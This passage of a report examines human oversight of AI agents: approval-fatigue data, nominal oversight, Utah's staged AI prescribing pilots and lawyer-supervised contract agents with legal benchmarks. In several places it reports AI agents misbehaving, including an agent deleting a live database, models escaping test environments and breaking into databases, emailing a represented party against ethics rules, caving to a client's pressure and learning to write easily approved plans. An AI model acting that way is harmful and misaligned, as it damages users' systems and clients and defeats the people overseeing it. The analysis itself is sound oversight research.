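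Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the check allowed. Based on these figures, the check missed 116 dangerous commands and people caught only about 5% of those, so 110 got past both. Adding human review after the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database, because the project wasn't theirs and nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and was arguing for its automated check. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that also blocked a lot of safe work would look just as good. But even if the true catch rate were three times as high, people would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands. The earlier examples of when review is worthwhile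 assumed that reviewers catch 80% or 90% of errors.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People choose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

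Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may be consistent with the results, because reviewing one planned change to a live database is a different task from answering a fiftieth request in the middle of other work. But the experiment offers no evidence that developers would review the single change well.

### Oversight in name only

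Passi and Singh think the usual remedy, putting a "human in the loop", often makes people responsible for oversight but gives them little ability to carry it out. They call this nominal oversight. For oversight to be effective, they say, a person must know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have some control over how it works, and be able to step in on time. They say agent developers concentrate on the last of these four because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

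Their main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

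Reviewing an agent's steps can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which few people would read to check two city names.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of ways an agent can fail. The failures the users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but if they are correct, reviewers will be most likely to miss the most severe failures.

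*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to people who supervise agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, even a tired user's approval counts as success, so the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

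One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user a result to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a longer plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures on interruptions suggest that people do adapt to some extent. There is still a strong case that approval fatigue is real, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner, since much of it comes from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The two critiques also aren't independent, because Passi is an author of both.

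Nominal oversight also affects who gets the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a *moral crumple zone*, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots, who were used to automated flight, suddenly had to take over.

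A permission request can put a developer in the same position. If an agent deletes a database after someone clicks "allow", the record will include that person's approval, but probably not that this was the sixtieth request of the day or that the text didn't indicate what the command would do. When ChatGPT gained an agent mode in 2025, OpenAI told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh cite this claim as an example of treating the user as the safety mechanism.

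A user who turns off all permission checks on a computer that holds live credentials, however, has made a choice and should answer for it. Blame is harder to assign in cases like PocketOS's, where Crane says nobody told the company what its token could do. A company that wants accountability to improve its safety should hold responsible whoever decides what the agent can access, since that person can prevent the next deletion and the employee who clicks to approve an action usually can't. Lawyers who sign unchecked work are in a different position because their signature carries a duty to the court.

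### Fewer approvals, in better places

Supporters of human approval can accept most of this criticism and still keep a person involved, by asking for approval much less often and only when the decision matters. Anthropic argued in its February study that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues include similar measures among their remedies. An agent could do low-risk work freely within fixed limits, group related changes for review, and stop for explicit confirmation before a step with serious consequences.

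The number of requests could fall sharply. Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million agent actions by its business customers and other developers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of around ten actions each. If the same share of those actions were irreversible, a user who now faces up to 40 requests in a session would see one irreversible action about every three sessions. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different users and the model may have misjudged some actions.

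Some products ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans give users more information than the usual request, which shows a raw command on a single line. Users are also more willing to reject plans. But approving a plan at the start wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent turned to deletion only after it ran into the credential problem. The plan for a routine task would probably not have mentioned deletion. Products that use plan approval also need a second barrier at the destructive command itself.

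The information in an approval request also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends showing whether the action can be undone. At Railway, a deletion made through the website could be undone, but the same deletion made by a program took effect immediately, and the command didn't show the difference. A request that read "This permanently deletes the live database and all its backups" would have been much harder to approve out of habit. The study also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because users may only be tired or under pressure to deliver.

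Asking less often probably won't be enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many requests. A rare, clearly worded warning might work much better, but the experiment didn't include one. Until someone tests this, a company would be unwise to rely on human approval alone to protect its live data from an agent. Access limits and protected backups come first, and approval can then cover the few dangerous actions the agent still needs to be able to take. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for similar safeguards: firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

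A company can also measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, called *canaries*, in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer notices them, much as Anthropic's experiment did with its fake commands. A reviewer who misses one might need a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance instead. Reviewers would then be blamed for missed canaries too.

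## Utah's AI prescriptions: loosening oversight in stages

An organisation can start by checking everything an AI system does, then check less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions, which American law normally allows only licensed professionals to write. In January 2026 Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions, and on October 5 Nolla Health began using it to issue new ones for acne. In both pilots, doctors start by approving every prescription in advance, then review them all afterwards, and finally review only a sample. Garfield, an AI law firm in England, has similarly moved from checking everything to checking a sample.

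### What the AI may prescribe

A Doctronic patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks these details against Surescripts, a service that shows which prescriptions a patient has filled. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to a pharmacy. The company set out these steps in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

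The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must refer the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

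Nolla's patients are adults with mild to moderate acne. They pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The system can offer only treatments applied to the skin and must choose from plans approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients who need anything else go to Nolla's clinicians.

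Nolla's AI makes the harder decision, because it must work out what a patient needs, while Doctronic's continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen. But a mistake with some of Doctronic's drugs could do far more harm.

### The rules Utah waived

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it temporarily suspend state rules so that companies could test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The Doctronic agreement relies on section 13-72-302 of the Utah Code. The Nolla agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relies on section 13-72-401. Each agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic's allows one extension of up to a year.

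For Doctronic, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a renewal. It relaxed some rules on remote medicine, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

Once advance review ends, a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never saw it. Without that last waiver, the doctor could become what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The waiver protects the doctor's licence, but it also means that nobody's licence depends on whether the renewal was right.

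Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device and could need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Who pays for a mistake

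Under both agreements, an injured patient can still sue the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the state agencies that arise from its work. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

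Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals made under the pilot. Nolla's agreement bans such disclaimers from the start.

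### Three stages of review

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | First 250 patients: a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | First 100 patients: two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Stage two | Next 1,000 patients: doctors review every decision afterwards | Up to 500 patients: a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
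| Stage three | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a referral or side effect |

Accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's third stage has weekly reviews of a sample, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers about 500 more patients, not the first 500.

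The differences are larger for Doctronic. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. If the categories are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors would review 2,250 renewals in advance. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, whereas the agreement requires doctors to check them all.

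To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores.

### What a clean record can show

If an AI makes a serious mistake in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of no serious mistakes in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 3% error rate, the chance of no serious mistakes in 100 cases is a little less than one in twenty. Statisticians therefore treat 100 clean cases as ruling out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above roughly 3%.

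The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no errors | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
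| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Nolla's condition of no serious adverse events is less strict than it sounds, because after 100 patients it rules out only rates above about 3%. The true rate could be well below that, or even zero. The 95% agreement target is also loose at that sample size. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet it, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%.

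The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only half, 100 cases with no mistakes found rule out error rates above about 6%, not 3%. Doctors who agree with the AI nearly every time may be prone to automation bias. They also see mainly the information the AI has collected, so they may not know if it left out a question. A prescription that looks right at review can still cause a side effect weeks later.

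Rare harms are the hardest to find. If one prescription in 10,000 seriously injures someone, there is a 95% chance that the first 500 cases will include no such injury. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At that injury rate, 50,000 renewals would seriously injure about five people.

Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean cases. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Even if the AI renewed every one, a 10% sample would give doctors about 26 cases a month to check, and reaching 30,000 would take nearly a century. Reviewing every case with a side effect, as Nolla plans to do, should find rare harm much sooner than a random sample of the same size, if patients report their side effects.

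The count of clean cases should arguably start again after any major update to the AI.

### What Doctronic has reported

Results from the pilot's first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of those the AI recommended. So out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that the first doctor didn't approve, including about two that the second doctor didn't approve either.

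The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. Only renewals that the first doctor rejected got a second review, so that review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent review.

Even the 91% is lower than the company's earlier figure. At launch, a state spokesperson said Doctronic's data showed a match with doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The company's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care appointments that found 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, but that was a different task, and two company founders co-wrote the study.

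Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious, which amounts to about nine in every 100 requests. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. This would save doctors' time, but some of the extra approvals could be wrong, and the results from the cautious version wouldn't show how many.

Later figures suggest that the AI handles a smaller share of requests from start to finish. Through September, it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. The 72% figure may cover only requests that reached a medical assessment, since some patients presumably give up before then or ask for a drug that isn't on the list.

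About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

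### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every refill calls for a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works. Without that decision, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

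The state refused a day later. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That approval is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't answer the objection to the third stage, when most renewals will go out without a doctor seeing them.

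The American College of Physicians objected to that later stage, in which an AI approves renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that an illness is getting worse. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". Bressman and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

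Doctronic's reply concerns patients who can't get an appointment. In a statement quoted by Medical Economics (2026), the company argued that renewing a blood pressure drug someone has taken unchanged for two years needs little clinical judgement. If that person runs out and has to wait three weeks for a doctor, skipped doses could raise their risk of a stroke. The state's May memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States linked to patients not taking their medicines. This is a serious harm, but the estimate includes people who stopped for reasons that easier renewals wouldn't fix.

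The state also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than the critics suggest. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve them in batches after limited review, and in most states pharmacists can supply an emergency refill using only the record of earlier refills. The comparison is fair, but the memorandum concedes that it has limits. A local pharmacist can talk to the patient in person, and a full medical record is most useful in cases of long-term illness.

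Despite this, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment. It didn't want to exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah's adults. The board and the company are both right about some patients, but without recent test results, it may be hard for the AI to tell a stable patient from one whose kidneys have begun to fail.

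The state has since involved doctors more. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office and the board have set up a joint working group, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

### Why the list matters as much as the accuracy

A list of permitted treatments limits the harm each mistake can do, however often the AI makes one. In a made-up example, a mistake with an acne cream costs $50 in irritated skin and a wasted month, while a mistake with a heart drug costs $100,000. After 100 cases without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, so the expected loss per prescription could be up to $1.50 for the cream and $3,000 for the heart drug. Taking the heart drug off the list is much easier than having doctors check the 200,000 cases, all without a mistake, needed to bring its figure down to $1.50.

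Reviewers also learn little about any one drug if the list is long. If Doctronic's first 250 patients were spread evenly across the 192 drugs, each drug would have only one or two cases. In practice, common drugs would account for most cases, and some drugs might not appear at all.

The original list included flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat. The May memorandum proposed removing it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. For patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memorandum proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, planned procedures and recent declines in health, such as signs of a stroke. Patients who answered yes to any question would be referred to a doctor. It also called for current laboratory results for these patients, although it says the list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

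Nolla's much shorter list needs fewer of these precautions, so its loose statistical tests are easier to accept. The AI could still cause harm by mistaking another skin disease for acne and delaying the right treatment.

Both companies hope to expand their AI prescribing. Doctronic's founders have mentioned injectable diabetes drugs, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that they also see a role for AI in prescribing for strep throat and urinary infections. Nolla is exploring birth control and would like to treat patients from the age of 13. As with Jonny Holmström's tiers of approval, each addition needs its own evidence. Thousands of successful acne prescriptions wouldn't show that the AI can recognise when a contraceptive pill would put a patient at high risk of blood clots.

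## Deal and contract work: agents supervised by a lawyer

Lawyers who handle company sales can let an agent read and draft freely inside the firm, while deciding themselves what to send out. They can't limit the agent to an approved list, as Utah's pilots limit an AI to approved drugs, because every deal has different contracts and the other side's lawyers keep changing them.

The best-known account of working this way comes from Zack Shapiro, a New York lawyer formerly at the large corporate firm Davis Polk (Law Bytes, *Zack Shapiro on the Claude AI-Native Law Firm*, 2026). His firm, Rains, has two people and more than 200 clients (More Than Lawyer, *How To Create a Claude-Native AI Law Firm with Zack Shapiro*, 2026). His February 2026 article on X about running deals with Anthropic's Claude had more than seven million views within three days (Legal Futures, *Legal agentic AI and the problem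 of rule-bending or breaking*, 2026).

### Shapiro's playbook

The playbook is a set of *skills*, instruction files that Claude loads when a task calls for them. Artificial Lawyer's *Lawyer Uses Claude Skills, Legal World Loses It…* (2026) quotes Shapiro as saying they encode "my analytical frameworks, my preferred formats, my voice". To create them, he gave Claude Anthropic's guide to skills and asked which ones would help his practice most, based on hundreds of their past conversations. After a few hours of refinement, he had six skills, covering contract review, tracked changes, drafting, client communication, legal research and policies. These details come from gu-log's *Claude Native Law Firm* (2026), an AI-produced retelling of his article.

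The skills resemble the frames that Calvanese and colleagues describe. They set out what to look for in a contract, how to rank problems by severity and which missing terms to check for, but Claude decides how to go through each document. Shapiro supplies the goal each time. In one example, he asks for a review from the vendor's side and explains that the vendor has little leverage and wants to close the deal, so Claude should concentrate on the points worth fighting for. If he wrote only "review this contract", Claude would have to guess what the client wanted.

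### The demand letter

Shapiro's main example is a company sale that was due to close in the morning. At 7 p.m. the night before, the buyer's lawyers sent a letter demanding new conditions on the escrow, which is money a third party holds until the parties meet agreed terms. They also wanted a different set of documents at closing and more exceptions, or carve-outs, in the indemnity, which is the promise to compensate the other side for certain losses. They implied that the buyer would otherwise walk away.

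Shapiro uploaded the letter, the purchase agreement and the disclosure schedules, which list facts and exceptions that qualify the agreement's statements. Within minutes, Claude compared every demand with the existing terms and found that two of the carve-outs contradicted statements the buyer's side had already confirmed in the schedules. A third conflicted with the agreement's section on fundamental matters and would have weakened the buyer's own protection after closing.

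Shapiro gave Claude each email as the exchange went on. Claude traced how a concession in one clause would affect the others and helped him decide which points to resist. By 11 p.m. he had a full set of replies that quoted the buyer's own language, and the deal closed the next morning, gu-log reports.

In the table, "delegated" means Claude did the step alone, "proposed" means Claude suggested something for Shapiro to approve, and "kept" means a person did the step.

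| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Choose the documents and explain the client's aims | Kept |
| Compare each demand with the agreed terms | Delegated |
| Trace the effects of each possible concession | Delegated |
| Decide which demands to resist | Proposed |
| Word the replies | Proposed |
| Send the replies to the buyer's lawyers | Kept |
| Accept the final terms | Kept, by the client |

In another of Shapiro's examples, the other side had returned a 40-page contract with its changes marked. Claude ranked the changes, drafted counter-language and offered three versions of a contentious clause. Shapiro picked the version that suited the parties' relationship, which Claude couldn't see. He also recognised from experience what a pattern in the other side's edits usually signals. Claude then entered his decisions in the Word file as tracked changes under his name and drafted the cover email. The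 job took less than an hour, and half of that was Shapiro's own thinking time.

The demand letter was a good task to delegate because confirming a contradiction is much quicker than finding one. Once Claude had identified the two passages, Shapiro could read both in a few minutes. But checking the three problems Claude reported would not have revealed a fourth if the letter had contained one.

This is one practitioner's account of his own success, and he chose the example. He estimates that three associates at a mid-sized firm would have worked all night, but nobody ran that comparison. Artificial Lawyer notes that people debated how the article was written and whether the use was typical, and describes the technique as unremarkable by 2026. To judge how reliable the technique is, a firm would also need to know how often Claude missed a conflict or invented one.

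### How well agents do legal work

Benchmarks give a broader picture because they include the failures. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Each task starts with an instruction like one a partner would give an associate. The instructions average 50 words and describe what the partner needs but not how to produce it, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). The agent gets a closed set of client documents and must produce a finished piece of work.

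In an example from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), an agent working on an acquisition must search the target company's contracts for change-of-control clauses, which may let a customer or lender back out if the company is sold, and write a report for the deal team. The benchmark has 1,251 tasks and 74,990 grading criteria, or about 60 per task, according to *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student paper. The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task.

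In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. By November, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score, 27.08%, in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) from the evaluation company Vals AI. Part of the increase may come from repairs to the benchmark. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet, and Vals AI stopped runs from failing just because the agent's context window was full.

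Gemini's work was better than its 27% pass rate suggests, since it met 96.3% of the individual criteria. If the criteria were independent, an agent with that record would pass about 10% of tasks with 60 criteria (0.963⁶⁰). Gemini did better than that, probably because its errors were concentrated in certain tasks. An agent would have to meet 99.8% of the criteria to pass nine in ten such tasks, again assuming independence.

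Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) argues that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound but leave out something critical. Even if a draft misses only two points out of 60, the lawyer reviewing it doesn't know which two.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a rule that a task scores zero if the work contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 such hallucinations per task, so it scored only 8.9%. The leader, Astra for Law 6.2, met slightly fewer criteria (94.4%) but averaged 0.03 hallucinations per task and scored 20.8%. Astra is much the better model for a lawyer who has to check the draft.

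Rankings also depend on how an evaluator runs the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came second at Artificial Analysis and twelfth at Vals AI. In Mercor's version, *Harvey LAB*, Claude Opus 5 led with 17.8%. A firm choosing a model would do better to try several on its own past matters.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested research instead of drafting. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions about American law, spending around four hours on each. Agents had up to three hours to search the web and court decisions. An answer failed if it lacked any required element, or if a cited link was invalid or didn't lead to the authority claimed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 42.9%. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 55.77% on the live leaderboard.

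Agents did worst on questions that required reconciling several authorities, especially conflicting ones. They passed 20.4% of these questions, compared with 29.9% of the rest. Models that ran more searches weren't more accurate. In another 4.3% of runs, the agent met every criterion for the answer and failed only because of a bad source, an error that a lawyer could catch by opening the links.

Shapiro's research skill makes Claude check its own citations before delivering a memo. Grupen and colleagues' results from Harvey's benchmark offer some support for this. Agents that checked and revised a draft scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, and those that skipped review scored 1.2 points lower. These are correlations, and the differences are small compared with the share of tasks that agents failed. As with Anthropic's two shop agents, a model checking its own work may also have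 the same blind spots it had when writing.

AI models grade both benchmarks. Drozdov and colleagues tested their grader against three attorneys on 341 criteria, and the grader agreed with the majority of them on 87.4%. The attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time, so competent lawyers would dispute some of the failures. Lawyers might also do badly on an all-or-nothing test. In an October 2025 study of legal research, three legal AI products and ChatGPT were more accurate than lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

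Agents in these tests only produce a document. In Litil Labs' *Malpractice Bench* (2026), they could also send emails, make phone calls and file documents over as many as 200 turns, while other agents played clients, opposing lawyers and officials. Eleven models each handled six simulated matters up to ten times, for a total of 641 runs. In half of the planned runs, something in the record was wrong.

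| Test | What the agent does | What counts as failure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's benchmark, run by Vals AI | Produces legal documents from a client file | Missing any criterion | 27.08% |
| Harvey's benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis | The same | Missing any criterion, or one material hallucination | 20.8% |
| Legal Research Bench, live leaderboard | Answers a research question with sources | Missing any required element, or a bad source | 55.77% |
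| Malpractice Bench | Represents a client by email, phone and court filings | Missing a required step, harming the client or breaking a professional rule | 26.7% |

### Does rogue behaviour matter for deal work?

A model that knows the law can still break the rules. An article in Legal Futures by Tom Sorell and Josh Kelsall of Warwick University and Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London starts from Shapiro's practice. They refer to tests by Anthropic and OpenAI in which models escaped from closed environments and broke into commercial and government databases. They think this happened because the training of general-purpose models has not prioritized following rules while carrying out a user's task. They ask whether the incidents have lessons for agents in legal practice.

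Shapiro's use of Claude differs from those incidents because Claude's messages reach the other side through him. It would have to get a false statement past him before it could mislead the buyer's lawyers. It could still do damage on his computer, where it can edit files and run code. Legal Geek's *From rogues to riches*, which also discusses the incidents, states flatly that legal AI is not going rogue.

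The comparison holds up better for the causes of the break-ins. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A model with only an email account can behave similarly.

In a simulated acquisition run by Litil Labs, GPT-6.2 Astra protected its client by stopping a wrongful release of $1.365 million from escrow and proving that the seller had tested the wrong software. But after learning on a phone call that the seller had a lawyer, it emailed the seller's president directly. Rule 4.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids such contact without the other lawyer's consent, partly to stop lawyers from taking advantage of people represented by another lawyer.

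Claude Fable 5.2 made the opposite mistake by giving in to its client. It noticed an illegal waiver of age-discrimination claims in a severance agreement and advised her not to sign. When she said money was tight, it took her through signing the agreement line by line. Claudius similarly gave in to customers who pressed it for discounts.

These are a company's own tests on only six matters, so the failure rates may not apply to ordinary deals. The tests do show that the two mistakes need different controls. A firm can prevent the forbidden email by giving the agent no means of sending one, but the agent's drafts can still contain bad advice or false statements. Litil Labs gives the example of telling the other side that an objection has been "filed and served" when the process server is still in the car park. A lawyer would have to know the facts to catch that error.

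### What law firms actually use

Shapiro, who published his article in February 2026, wasn't the only lawyer working with agents. Yet Bajina writes in *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?* that two months later the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, reported no evidence that anyone was using agentic AI in legal practice.

The difference is partly due to definitions. The Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* describes agentic AI as systems that set goals, plan actions and carry them out without needing human instruction, and distinguishes them from "AI agents", which work within limits that people set. Shapiro starts each task and states the goal, so even his practice isn't agentic by this definition. The finding is therefore good evidence that firms weren't letting software run legal matters by itself, but not that they weren't using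 agents at all.

Law firms' descriptions suggest close supervision. Law Gazette reports that Bird & Bird, the first firm to deploy the legal AI product Legora, keeps a person in the loop for every approved tool. Another firm requires anyone who creates something with AI to say so, check it and be able to provide the sources. SCL's *AI in Legal Practice* likewise describes most "agentic" AI in legal work as supervised generation, in which software produces text for a lawyer to review.

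These accounts describe policies, so they don't show whether lawyers check any more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. A law firm could find out by planting known errors in a few drafts.

Vendors are selling software that does more on its own. *Who supervises the system?* (2026), by Scott Meyers and Michael Adler of the American law firm Akerman, describes products that take in a legal matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. Lawyers may take time to adopt them. The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* reports that many executives expect white-collar workers outside software engineering to need time to use the latest tools well.

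### The duties of an American lawyer

Each American state sets its own rules for lawyers, usually based on the Model Rules. Three of these rules matter most for supervising an agent:

- Rule 1.1 requires competence, which means the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Comment 8 tells lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.
- Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules. Lawyers who directly supervise other lawyers have a similar duty.
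- Rule 5.3 extends these duties to people who aren't lawyers but assist them. In 2012 the American Bar Association (ABA) changed the title from nonlawyer "Assistants" to "Assistance", and the comments came to cover services that rely on technology.

If Shapiro hired 50 associates and installed his skills on all their computers, as gu-log suggests he could, Claude would apply his methods to every contract. He would still have to make sure the associates checked its work. Under Rule 5.1, a partner could be responsible for the associates' violations if the partner knew they were sending out Claude's work unread and did nothing while there was still time to limit the harm.

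The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In an example close to deal work, a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already read a smaller set and found the tool's summaries of it accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read the rest.

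To protect confidentiality, the opinion also requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users give it. Standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. Shapiro puts an AI clause in his engagement letters, and such a clause is easier to defend if the firm has also stopped the vendor from training models on its data, as he advises.

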